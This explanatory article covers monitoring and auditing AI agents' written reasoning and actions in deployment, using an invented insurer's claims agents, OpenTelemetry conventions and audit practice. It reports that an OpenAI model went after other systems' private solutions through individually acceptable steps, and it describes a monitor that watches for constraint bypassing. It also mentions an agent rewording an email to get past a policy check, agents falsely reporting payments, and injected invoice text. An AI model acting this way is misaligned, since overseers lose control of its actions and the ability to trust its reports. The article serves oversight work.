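# Monitoring and auditing AI model reasoning at deployment scale

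## What does it mean to monitor or audit a model's reasoning?

Companies use AI language models to answer customers, read documents, write software and settle claims, often without a person looking at each result. Many of these models write out a line of reasoning before they answer. Monitoring a model's reasoning means checking that text and the model's actions continuously while the system is running, so that someone can step in when it goes wrong. Auditing means judging a body of such text and actions against stated criteria, and reporting the verdict and how sure the auditor is of it. Monitoring in this sense grew out of software engineering, and auditing grew out of fields such as accounting and quality management. Each still uses some practices from the fields it came from.

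### Reasoning models and agents

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The simplest kind starts its reply immediately. Such a model has to get everything right on the first try, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use Claude models. A reasoning model first writes intermediate text in which it restates the question, tries an approach, checks the result and perhaps switches to another approach. It then draws on this text to write its answer. People call the intermediate text the chain of thought, thinking or, most plainly, written reasoning.

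Anthropic gives the example of a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model divides 1071 by 462 and gets a remainder of 147, divides 462 by 147 and gets a remainder of 21, finds that 21 divides 147 exactly, and answers 21. Anyone can check these three divisions, which is why reviewers want to read written reasoning. The steps come from a summary that Anthropic shows in place of the longer original reasoning. Harder problems take much more text, and OpenAI's documentation gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

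The software developer Armin Ronacher describes a model's written reasoning as ordinary output that training has taught the model to put in a scratchpad before the final answer. In the format of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, one marker opens the analysis and another opens the answer, and a small program sorts the two into separate streams. The written reasoning is therefore a product of the model's computation, not a record of it. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what determined the answer, and nobody should assume it is high.

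An agent is a model together with a program that lets it act by giving it tools, such as a database search or a function that sends a letter. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a pattern that agents still follow, in which the model alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. An action, often a Wikipedia search in the paper, uses a tool and returns an observation. A thought has no outside effect and only adds text to the model's context. If cₜ is the context at step t and aₜ is a thought, then cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ), and the model chooses its next action based on this longer context. A mistaken thought therefore also stays in the context and can cause errors in every later step.

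Yao and colleagues also read 200 of these records by hand, half of which ended in correct answers. Of 50 correct answers from the alternating method, 3 came with invented reasoning or facts; of 50 from a model that reasoned without tools, 7 did. The models of 2022 were far weaker than today's and the samples were small, so the rates themselves are of little use now. But the category is worth keeping in mind, because a reviewer who looks only at answers will pass all ten. (The paper calls the thoughts "reasoning traces", as many people do. It is an unlucky name, since to a software engineer a trace is something else.)

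Present-day products run the loop as *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final message. One turn of the conversation can include hundreds of tool calls.

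An AI agent at an insurance company might receive a claim for a burst pipe. It writes that it needs the customer's policy and calls the policy database. It reads the policy, writes that it covers water damage but not the pipe, calls a second tool to check the plumber's invoice, and sends a letter offering to pay part of the bill. Everything from receiving the task to ending it is one session, including the written reasoning, the tool calls with their results, and the letter.

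A session like this usually involves two organisations. The provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, develops and serves the model. The deployer uses the model, and here it is the insurer, which wrote the agent's instructions and owns the databases. This split affects who can review the reasoning, because the model generates it on the provider's computers, and OpenAI and Anthropic give their customers a summary at most.

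### What software engineers monitor

Long before language models, companies that ran large websites developed application performance monitoring to check whether their systems were working. It tracks the speed, errors, load and resource use of software using telemetry, the data that a running system emits about itself. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for such data, divides telemetry into metrics, logs and traces in its *Observability primer*.

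A metric is a number that summarizes activity over a period of time, such as requests per minute or the share of requests that failed. A log is a timestamped message that a component wrote when something happened. Almost all software writes logs, but a single line often doesn't show whose request it belonged to. A trace makes that connection by recording the path of one request through all the services that worked on it. It consists of spans, each of which is one timed step with a name, a start, an end and some labels.

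*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that Google had been using for more than two years to trace requests across its services. A single web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each run by a different team, so an engineer who noticed slow searches might not know which service was at fault. Dapper attached an identifier to each request it traced. Every service that handled part of the request recorded its work as a span, with that identifier and a pointer to the span that had called it. Dapper then used the spans to reconstruct the request as a tree.

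When Dapper traced every request, web searches took 16.3% longer on average, but when it traced 1 request in 1,024, the engineers could not measure any slowdown. They found the smaller sample adequate for busy services, reasoning that any pattern worth noticing would appear thousands of times. To protect privacy, Dapper also left out the content of messages between services. It recorded names and timings, and developers could choose to add more.

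Someone still has to decide what to look for in all this data. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's handbook on keeping large services running, recommends four "golden signals" for teams that can monitor only four things. The right-hand column applies them to the insurer.

| Signal | What it measures | For the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Time taken to serve a request | Seconds from the claim's arrival to the letter |
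| Traffic | Demand on the system | Sessions started per minute |
| Errors | Rate of requests that fail | Share of sessions that crash or time out |
| Saturation | How full the most constrained resource is | Share of the provider's usage limit already taken up |

When a signal looks wrong, the monitoring system alerts an engineer. Google advises that every urgent alert should require action, because people who receive too many alerts begin to skim or ignore them, including the real ones.

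The errors row includes faults of reasoning, which are difficult to detect. Google counts a request as failed if it breaks down outright, takes longer than promised, or returns a success code with the wrong content. Faults of reasoning are of the third kind. For example, a letter that refuses a claim for a bad reason goes out on time and with a success code. Equipment at the edge of the system can catch most outright breakdowns, but only an end-to-end test will catch wrong content.

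Vendors now sell an extended version of the practice as "AI observability". In *What is AI observability?*, written for IBM, which sells such tools, Robertson and Kosinski (2025) recommend also measuring token use, gradual changes in a model's behaviour and the quality of responses. They also list logs of every tool call and, with the large qualification "when available", logs of how an agent arrived at a decision.

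### Monitoring and auditing

Google's chapter defines monitoring as collecting and displaying real-time quantitative data about a system. Operators do this so they can respond. Monitoring a model's reasoning has the same purpose, but the system produces no number that measures whether the reasoning was sound, so a person or a program has to read the session. At high volume, the reader will mostly be a monitor, an automated reviewer that labels sessions as faulty or not and is often itself an AI model. The insurer might run a monitor on each letter before it goes out and hold the flagged ones for a claims handler. How well this can work depends partly on what the monitor gets to read. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how accurately a given monitor can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour from the material it is given.

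Engineers distinguish black-box monitoring, which tests what a user would see, from white-box monitoring, which uses data from inside the system. Reading the agent's letters is black-box monitoring. Reading its written reasoning resembles white-box monitoring, but it is somewhat less direct than reading a processor gauge, because the reasoning is more text from the model under review.

An audit, by contrast, is a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging how far the thing under examination meets a set of criteria, according to the definition in international standards that the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces. Auditors must not be responsible for what they examine. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the international standards body ISO, allows the criteria to be a company's own policies, laws and regulations, published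 standards, or a combination of these. ISO also classifies audits by who conducts them. An audit is first-party if the insurer's internal audit department examines the claims agents, second-party if the insurer examines its model provider, and third-party if an outside body examines the insurer to certify it.

An audit conclusion is of limited use unless readers know how far to trust it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company they are auditing, while at the highest they can rule out significant deception by that company. The paper covers companies that develop the most capable models, but the same reasoning applies to businesses that deploy them. "We found no serious faults" means little to a reader who does not know how many sessions the auditor read or who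 picked them. A usable conclusion for the insurer would be, for example, "With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 500 of last quarter's motor claims sessions contained a serious fault."

Monitoring is usually continuous and auditing periodic, but Brundage and colleagues want automated checks to run between the periodic examinations, because a change to the model or to the software around it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Independence and purpose distinguish auditing from monitoring more reliably than timing does. The insurer's operations team watches the monitor so that it can stop a bad letter, while an auditor from outside that team draws a conclusion for other people to rely on. The auditor may well use the monitor's labels as evidence, and then has to examine the monitor too.

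A monitor can miss faulty sessions and flag sound ones, and every field that has to find rare things describes these mistakes with the same few figures. The true positive rate is the share of faulty sessions that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of sound sessions that it flags. Prevalence is the share of all sessions that are faulty, which depends on the agents, not the monitor. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are faulty. The claims handler with a queue of flags notices precision, which depends on the other three figures. Where faults are rare, even a low false positive rate can fill the queue with sound sessions.

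### An insurer with a million sessions a month

Suppose the insurer runs 40 applications built on agents, for motor claims, household claims, travel claims and so on, which together handle 1,000,000 sessions a month. That is an average of 25,000 per application, though some will be far busier than others. Suppose also that 1 session in 1,000 contains a serious reasoning fault, which makes 1,000 such sessions a month. The company is invented, and so are the figures, which are round to make calculation easy. The rate of 1 in 1,000 is not an estimate of how often real agents go wrong.

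Here, a session contains a serious reasoning fault if the decision depends on a step that was wrong given the information the agent had or should have looked up, and if a competent claims handler would not accept a decision based on that step. The typical case is an agent that refuses a claim under an outdated policy when the current one was in the database. It is also a serious fault to treat a missing receipt as proof of fraud, or to approve a payment without checking that the customer's cover was still in force.

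Some bad sessions fall outside the definition. If the policy database is down and the agent gives up, that is a software failure, which ordinary monitoring will detect. If the agent pays a claim based on a forged invoice that no handler could have recognised, the payment is a mistake but the reasoning was sound. Nor is the reasoning at fault when a customer is furious about a refusal that the policy plainly supports. The definition does include some sessions with the right outcome. An agent that refuses a claim under the old policy has reasoned badly even if the new policy would also exclude the claim, and tomorrow it may wrongly refuse a customer whom the new policy covers.

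The insurer does not know the 1 in 1,000 figure. It can count its sessions exactly, but it learns of a reasoning fault only when a customer complains or someone reads the session and recognises the fault.

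## How does this differ from monitoring ordinary software?

A washing machine floods a customer's kitchen on 12 March, and she claims on her household insurance. Her policy renewed on 1 March with new wording that covers leaks from appliances. The old wording, which excluded them, is still in the insurer's database. A claims agent opens the old wording and refuses to pay. The table shows this session first as application performance monitoring records it and then as a person reading it would see it.

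| Step | What the trace records | What a reviewer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | 2.1 seconds, success | The agent writes that it needs the customer's policy |
| Policy search | 0.3 seconds, success | The search returns the old wording and the current one |
| Document fetch | 0.2 seconds, success | The agent opens the old wording |
| Model call | 6.4 seconds, success | The agent writes that the policy excludes leaks from appliances |
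| Letter | 0.5 seconds, success | The letter refuses the claim and quotes the exclusion accurately |

The middle column shows no sign of a fault. The session took 9.5 seconds, every call returned a success code, and the trace would look much the same if the agent had opened the right document. A reviewer who saw only the letter would probably pass it too, because it quotes a real clause. To find the fault, the reviewer needs the date of the leak, both wordings of the clause with their dates, and a record of which one the agent opened.

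### Faults without an error code

Software returns an error code when one of its checks fails, for example because a file is missing or a database takes too long to answer. In the kitchen claim, every check passed. The insurer should add a check that rejects any wording that had expired by the date of the damage. But people can only write checks for faults they have thought of, and an agent that reads and writes free text can go wrong in more ways than anyone will list.

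Statistics on failed calls leave such sessions out. Both model calls in the kitchen claim, for example, would count as successes. *State of AI Engineering*, a report by the monitoring company Datadog, draws on telemetry from more than a thousand of its customers. It reports that 5% of model calls ended in an error in February 2026 and 2% in March. Rate limits, the caps providers place on usage, caused 60% of the errors in February and almost a third in March. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026), 101 agent sessions passed an execution check, but 26 of them had a lowest score below 0.8 on a separate measure.

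An agent can even turn a software error into a plausible but false report. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal-assistant system in which a logging bug saved an error page where the system expected news. The model that wrote the user's digest turned the error messages into a confident article about a crisis at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No alarm went off. Over eight weeks Wu documented 22 incidents, which had gone undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the output caught about 70% of these failures, while more than 4,000 automated tests mostly kept passing. The study covers one system with one operator and includes only incidents that the alarms missed, so the 70% does not describe failures in general.

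A larger comparison supports this. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automated alarms, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Some of that gap is probably because the AI services were less mature. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their alarms were adapted from ones for older kinds of service.

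### No answer key, and no exact repeat

A test of ordinary software compares its output with what the specification requires. The insurer can test its premium calculator this way, but many claims decisions have no specified answer to compare against. The kitchen claim is clear to anyone who has read both wordings, but two competent handlers may disagree about whether a customer took "reasonable care" of a bicycle. Even when a right answer exists, the insurer may learn it only months later, when a customer complains.

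Most customers do not complain. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, counted fewer than 263,000 appeals against about 85 million denied claims for in-network care under marketplace health plans in 2024, according to figures reproduced by the website Likelier. That is about 0.3%, and insurers reversed 34% of the appealed denials. At the same rate, the hypothetical insurer would receive complaints about roughly 3 of its 1,000 faulty sessions a month. The real number would probably be higher, since customers with a good case presumably complain more often. But the customer with the flooded kitchen may well remember the exclusion from last year's policy and not realise they have a case.

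Running the session again may not settle the matter either. An engineer who suspects a bug in ordinary software repeats the input and usually gets the same output, although bugs that depend on timing often disappear under investigation. Language models normally choose each token with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how much, but turning it down to zero does not remove all the variation. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that at temperature zero gpt-4o-mini, an older small model from OpenAI, gave different outputs for identical input about a quarter of the time. One cause is the way the provider's computers group requests into batches. Different outputs can still express the same decision.

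If the claims agent opens the wrong wording in 1 of every 10 attempts at the kitchen claim, the chance that ten reruns all come out right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An engineer who saw ten correct reruns could easily close the case as impossible to reproduce. The insurer therefore has to judge the original session from a record made at the time. The agent's steps matter as well as its result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures separately whether an agent succeeds consistently at a repeated task and whether it takes similar steps each time, and warns that varying steps complicate compliance auditing.

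### Free text and a model that can change

Written reasoning can't be summarized in a histogram the way a million response times can. The amount of text is also growing. Datadog found that the average number of tokens per request more than doubled within a year for the median customer. The text also contains names, illnesses and bank details. Dapper could leave such content out because its users were looking for delays, but the insurer needs the policy wording to find the fault in the kitchen claim. Datadog's analysts estimated some token counts from character counts to avoid taking in sensitive data.

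Another difference is that the insurer does not control the most important part of its system, the model. When ordinary software misbehaves, engineers first suspect the latest change to the code. But the insurer's agents send their prompts to an endpoint, an address on the provider's computers, and the model there can change while the insurer's code stays the same. Many providers offer endpoints tied to a dated version of a model, which suggests that the model will not change. Yet *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that providers may alter the serving software, the hardware or the model itself, and that third parties largely do not check. Other outside services change too, but if a payment service alters the format of its replies, the insurer's program will probably crash. A changed model still returns fluent text, and *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability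 and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that the endpoint's uptime, latency and throughput can look normal.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, devised a cheap way to detect such changes. They searched for prompts on which two tokens tie as the most likely start of the reply. At temperature zero, such a prompt sometimes yields one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. They sent up to five of these prompts to each of 53 endpoints every day for 23 days and found lasting changes at 8 endpoints. In one case, the provider's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one. Hourly checks would cost about half a dollar per endpoint per year. From these checks, the insurer could learn that something had changed, but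 not whether its claims decisions had got worse.

Changes can also come from a provider's tools. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that lowered the quality of its coding agent and of its toolkit for building agents. One was meant to clear old written reasoning just once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept clearing it every turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users found it forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests had all missed the bug, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. Customers who called the model directly were unaffected.

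### Judging the whole session

Each step of the kitchen claim is ordinary by itself. Agents routinely open documents, and an exclusion is a valid reason to refuse a claim. The fault shows only when a reviewer compares the document the agent opened with the one it skipped, so a monitor that rates each call separately could pass all five.

Shopping agents show a similar pattern in *RealWorldShop* (2026), a benchmark that scores both single replies and complete sessions. Every system scored lower on sessions than on replies, and the gap was larger in long sessions and when the customer wanted several things at once. Good replies did not guarantee a good session, though the exact size of the gap means little because the session score also covers harder skills, such as keeping track of changes in what the customer wants.

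Many safety controls for AI assistants judge single actions, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods and tried out in limited internal use. In one session, the model had a problem to solve and tried to get other systems' private solutions. OpenAI writes that each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. The company's tests before deployment had not captured this kind of behaviour, and it paused access to the model.

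OpenAI then added a monitor that reads the entire session as it unfolds and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews it and lets the model continue if the alarm was false. The company also turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done in a session. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the misses to be low in severity. It restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later.

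OpenAI gives no figure more exact than "considerably more", and it reports neither a true positive rate nor a false positive rate. It describes the first version as deliberately conservative and says it is still reducing unnecessary interruptions. The replay was also a rough test, because a replayed session may not go wrong in the same way as the original. The case for reading whole sessions does not depend on these rates, but without them readers cannot estimate how many of the insurer's faulty sessions such a monitor would catch, or how many sound ones it would stop.

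### What practitioners told NIST

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected the difficulties that people in the field report. The document, also known as NIST AI 800-4, comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In April and May 2025, the center held three online workshops: the first for 33 experts from federal agencies, the second for 26 from outside government, and the third for 157 people through NIST's AI Consortium. The team also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team settled on six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column applies them to the insurer.

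| Category | What it asks | For the claims agents |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Do they still apply the right policy? |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Do sessions finish, and on time? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Can customers understand the letters? |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Can text hidden in an invoice steer a decision? |
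| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Do refusals follow insurance law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do wrongful refusals fall mostly on one group? |

Application performance monitoring belongs mainly in the operational row, and the kitchen claim is a failure of functionality. Rao and colleagues write that the automated tools inherited from software development and earlier machine learning cover "only a small collection of the measures required" for more advanced AI systems.

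Scarce ground truth is one of the main barriers they found. Reliable labels for what the system should have done are often late, expensive or unavailable, which also makes slow declines in performance hard to notice. Another barrier is fragmented logging. The insurer's policy database, its agent program and its provider may each keep their own logs, which someone has to combine before anyone can review the session. Participants also worried that monitoring would invade users' privacy, and the literature includes a warning that human reviewers may not keep up with the volume. Participants lacked trusted standards for any of this, and one asked how monitoring differs from an audit.

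The report records what experts said and wrote, but doesn't measure how common or serious each barrier is. Its literature review stopped in June 2025, so it omits later tools. Some of the barriers are also old, since Google built Dapper to overcome its own fragmented records.

### What carries over

AI monitoring tools seem to have more in common with ordinary software monitoring than their marketing implies. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey, found that most tools for agents collect the familiar metrics, logs and traces and add functions such as evaluation. Arize AX builds its traces on OpenTelemetry, and Cisco bought an AI monitoring startup to pair its product with Splunk, Cisco's existing monitoring platform. Whiting (2026) covers both examples in *The 10 Coolest AI Observability And Governance Tools Of 2026 (So Far)*, a list for the trade outlet CRN, but repeats the usual pitch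 that many companies are "flying blind" and that tracking AI systems is "a whole different story" from what mature tools do. Companies that sell AI monitoring have an interest in exaggerating this difference.

A trace already links the steps of one session, and reviewers have to judge whole sessions, so the trace is the natural place to attach the documents and the reasoning. Sampling carries over less directly. At Dapper's rate of 1 in 1,024, a sample of the insurer's million sessions would contain about 977 sessions and about one serious fault.

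The practice of limiting alerts is also worth keeping. The team behind Bigtable, a storage system at Google, received so many alerts that it often missed the problems that affected users. It disabled the email alerts and temporarily relaxed its performance target, which gave the engineers time to repair the underlying faults. A claims team whose monitor flags too many sound sessions would face the same choice. Incident reviews also carry over to AI systems, with limits. When Wu reviewed 15 incidents, the system's automated rule checks had prevented none of them in advance, but checks written afterwards could block 87% from recurring. OpenAI followed the same practice when it turned its incidents into tests.

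Many failures of AI applications are also ordinary software failures. Of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, 49.8% involved degraded performance, 35.7% were failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved invalid output returned without an error. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a follow-up to Wu's study, tried to automate the way a reader notices bad output, but found that 16 of 24 incidents had left no faulty text. In some of these, someone had skipped a deployment step, and in another, a gateway had failed silently. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) traced missing conversation turns to two processes that overwrote each other's copy of the history, a mistake database engineers have known about for decades. Their catalogue has a category for failures of the model itself, but they found no case with good enough evidence to include.

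These counts cover only failures that somebody noticed. Someone will eventually notice a dead gateway, but a wrongful refusal in a well-written letter may never enter an incident database. The Microsoft figures also end in early 2024, when companies had far fewer agents in use. The counts are therefore weak evidence that reasoning faults are rare, but they do give the insurer a good reason to keep its ordinary monitoring. For example, if an overnight update fails and leaves last year's wordings in the policy database, the agents will wrongly refuse hundreds of claims, and the update job's error log will probably show the cause long before a reviewer could work it out from the letters.

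## What would a record of reasoning have to contain?

Suppose the customer with the flooded kitchen complains in June, and the insurer asks an investigator to find out why the agent refused her claim in March. The investigator can work only from what the insurer's systems saved at the time, so the insurer has to decide in advance which questions an investigator should be able to answer from the record.

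*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines rules that a program can check, such as a rule that a certain tool requires the user's prior approval. An auditor who checks such a rule against a record can find that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record does not settle the question. The paper shows that if even one field the rule needs is missing from every relevant entry, the record can never settle the question, however many events it contains.

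In the kitchen claim, the rule is that an agent may refuse a claim only under the wording in force on the date of the damage. An insurer that logs every document its agents open, but not the version, cannot check this rule for any of its million sessions a month. Nian and colleagues admit that the result is not deep, but it suggests writing down the rules first and then deriving the fields from them. Rules that call for judgement, such as whether a customer took "reasonable care" of a bicycle, don't reduce to fields, so the record needs enough text for a person to form a view.

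### Six questions about one refusal

The investigator might begin with the agent's instructions. The record needs their text and version, the definitions of the tools the agent could use, the version of the agent program and the sampling settings, such as temperature. It also needs the names of both the model the agent requested and the model that answered, because the two may differ slightly. For example, a request for gpt-4o might go to the dated version gpt-4o-2024-08-06, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026). With these fields, the investigator can check whether wrongful refusals began with a new prompt or a new model.

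For each model call, the record needs the whole context, including the documents the agent retrieved and their versions. It should also list search results the agent did not open, since in the kitchen claim the unopened document was the right one. When the context grows too long, many agent programs replace the older part with a summary, and the model then works from that summary. If the summary leaves out the date of the leak, every later step can be reasonable and the refusal can still be wrong. The record therefore has to keep the summary, the text it replaced, and a link between them. Similarly, for agents that condense their stored memories, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes logging the identifiers and hashes (short fingerprints computed from the text) of the source passages, along with the identifiers of any entries that are now out of date.

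The record should also contain the reasoning the agent wrote while reaching its decision, in whatever form the provider returns it, labeled as the original or a summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to log how an agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. An insurer can store the goals and rejected plans if the agent wrote them down. Influence is harder to record because it is causal. The log can show that a document was in the context and that the reasoning mentions it, but testing whether the document changed the decision requires rerunning the agent with only that document altered.

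The record of an agent's actions needs every tool call with its arguments and result, including calls that failed. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries customer records and then tries to send an email. A policy check blocks the email, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second attempt. A log that showed only the query and the sent email would look harmless, and an auditor reading it couldn't tell a clean run from one that worked around the check. If the agent hands part of the job to a sub-agent, the record also has to link the two.

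To establish an agent's authority, the record has to show on whose behalf it acted and what that person or department allowed it to do. If a person approved something, recording only "approved" is not enough. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) lists eight things that can get lost between an approval and the action, including which object the person approved, which items out of a set, and whether they later revised the decision. If a claims handler approves two of three repair invoices and then withdraws one of those approvals, the record has to show that only one invoice was still approved when the money went out.

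Last, the investigator needs to know what happened afterward, such as whether the letter reached the customer, whether she complained, and whether a handler overturned the decision. Most of this information comes from other systems weeks after the session ends, so those systems need the session's identifier to attach it to the right record. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* also recommends keeping evidence of effects that someone can observe independently of the agent. For a payment, that means the entry in the bank's system, because an agent can report a payment it never made.

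### The OpenTelemetry conventions

The insurer can take some of these field names from OpenTelemetry, which formed a group in April 2024 to write conventions for generative AI. These conventions are agreed names and formats that let one company's tools read telemetry from another company's software. They represent a session as a tree of spans. The top span, `invoke_agent`, has a `chat` span below it for each model call, an `execute_tool` span for each tool call and a `retrieval` span when the agent searches a document store. The kitchen claim would produce one `invoke_agent` span with five spans below it.

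Each span carries attributes, which are labelled values. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the span for a model call can record the provider, the model requested, the model that answered, the temperature, the number of input and output tokens, and why the model stopped writing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's name, version and ID, and a conversation ID.

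None of these attributes contains text from the session. The conventions have fields for instructions, messages, tool arguments and tool results, but software that follows them should leave those fields empty unless the deployer opts in. The reasons are storage cost, regulation and the need to keep customers' data away from people who only need to see timings. OpenTelemetry's Python code also captures no content by default. An insurer that installs the software with its default settings will therefore get much the same record of the kitchen claim as from ordinary monitoring, plus model names and token counts.

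A deployer who opts in can put the text directly on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable mainly for testing, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for production. The software may have an option to shorten long messages, but a shortened policy document could easily lose the clause or date that decides the case. If the software supports uploading content separately, it should do so whether or not sampling keeps the span. An operations team can then keep a small sample of traces while the insurer keeps the text of every session.

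This format has a place for written reasoning. OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* shows a model's reply to a request for a joke split into a part with the type "reasoning", in which the model looks for a pun on the word "trace", and a part with the joke. The software can record only the reasoning that the provider sends. Wang (2026) writes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the AI gateway vendor TrueFoundry, that the conventions do not expose hidden model reasoning.

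By default, the deployer instead gets a count of reasoning tokens. Version 1.41 of the conventions added an attribute for this count, which OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the full list of attributes, defines as the number of output tokens a model used for reasoning. The output total already includes these tokens, so adding the two figures counts them twice. The count helps explain a bill, and a sudden change in its average might be the first sign that a provider has altered a model. But it doesn't record the content of the reasoning. If the claims agent used 412 tokens to reason from the expired wording, it might have used about 412 to reason from the current one, so the count may not show which wording it used.

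The table sets the investigator's questions against the list of attributes as it stood in June 2026.

| Question | Fields the record needs | What the conventions offer |
|---|---|---|
| What instructions did the agent have? | Instructions, tool definitions, sampling settings, versions of prompt, model and agent program | Most of it, with the texts opt-in. A prompt has a name but no separate version |
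| What did it see? | Full context of every call, retrieved documents and their versions, any summary that replaced earlier text | Messages and documents, both opt-in. No field marks a summary as a replacement |
| What did it write? | Written reasoning, labelled as original or summary, and the answer | Both texts, opt-in. No such label |
| What did it do? | Tool calls with arguments and results, failed attempts, links to sub-agents | Tool names, errors and nested spans. Arguments and results are opt-in |
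| On whose authority? | Person or department, permissions, approvals | Nothing |
| What followed? | Delivery, complaints, reversals, reviewers' verdicts | Evaluation scores with explanations. Nothing on complaints or reversals |

The kitchen claim depends on a document. Under the conventions, a record should include at least an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document. That is enough if the insurer gives every wording its own identifier. If its database instead overwrites the old wording with the new one under the same identifier, the March record will lead the investigator to a document that the agent never saw.

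The conventions are also unfinished. In June 2026 the project moved them to their own repository, and the old page now has only a short notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. Wang found that as of 21 August the new repository had no official release and still marked the conventions as "Development", meaning names and structures may change. It had also added operations missing from the June list, such as one for planning, so some gaps in the table may close.

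Vendors' software also does not always follow the conventions. In the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026), an engineer at Datadog, ranked more than a dozen libraries by how well they followed them. Some replaced the standard names with their own before the data reached the monitoring system. One used the right names but sent every value as text, including token counts. When names do not match, dashboards show zeros without an error. The ranking is one engineer's opinion, and Groves thought the libraries were improving quickly. But the insurer's 40 applications may be built on several frameworks, and the insurer should compare the raw output of each with the conventions before an auditor relies on it.

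### Authority and approval

The empty row in the table has drawn the sharpest criticism. The company TinyFish argues in a commentary that the conventions are designed for a reader who is looking for bugs. They identify the agent's software and record a tool's inputs and outputs. They have no attribute for whether a policy permitted the call, whether a person approved it, or whether it stayed within the agent's permissions. OpenTelemetry's own introduction to the subject, *Inside the LLM Call*, is also written for someone looking for bugs. It opens with an agent that took 45 seconds to answer a simple question, and the problem is to find out whether the model, a slow tool or a retry loop was to blame.

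Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that authority cannot, in general, be worked out afterwards from the rest of the trace. They use "delegation" for a grant of authority from a person or service to an agent. Suppose two claims handlers each give the same agent a task on the same afternoon. The agent looks up both policies in one batch and then sends a letter, and the log records the agent's own account as the actor throughout. The log would be identical whichever handler's task authorized the letter.

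The log contains a set of events E, the causal links between them, and each event's attributes. An authorisation relation R assigns every event to a delegation. If the attributes do not encode the delegation, then at least two different relations, R and R′, fit exactly the same log. The paper's worked example does not quite succeed, because its two alternatives assign the same events to the same delegation, but the proof does not depend on it. The result follows almost directly from the assumption, since delegations cannot be recovered from a log that does not record them. Still, it rules out the common shortcut of guessing from timestamps who authorised an action.

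A session identifier doesn't solve the problem either. Retries can produce several sessions under one delegation, sub-agents may open their own sessions, and a flat identifier cannot show that one agent passed its authority to another. Mishra and Sharad want systems to attach a delegation identifier to each event as it happens, and to keep a separate record of how each delegation descends from another. OpenTelemetry can carry such an identifier as a custom attribute, but its conventions don't define what the attribute means, so a missing value might mean that nobody delegated the action or that the software failed to log it. Mishra and Sharad both work at Splunk, Cisco's monitoring business, which has a commercial interest in selling such a remedy.

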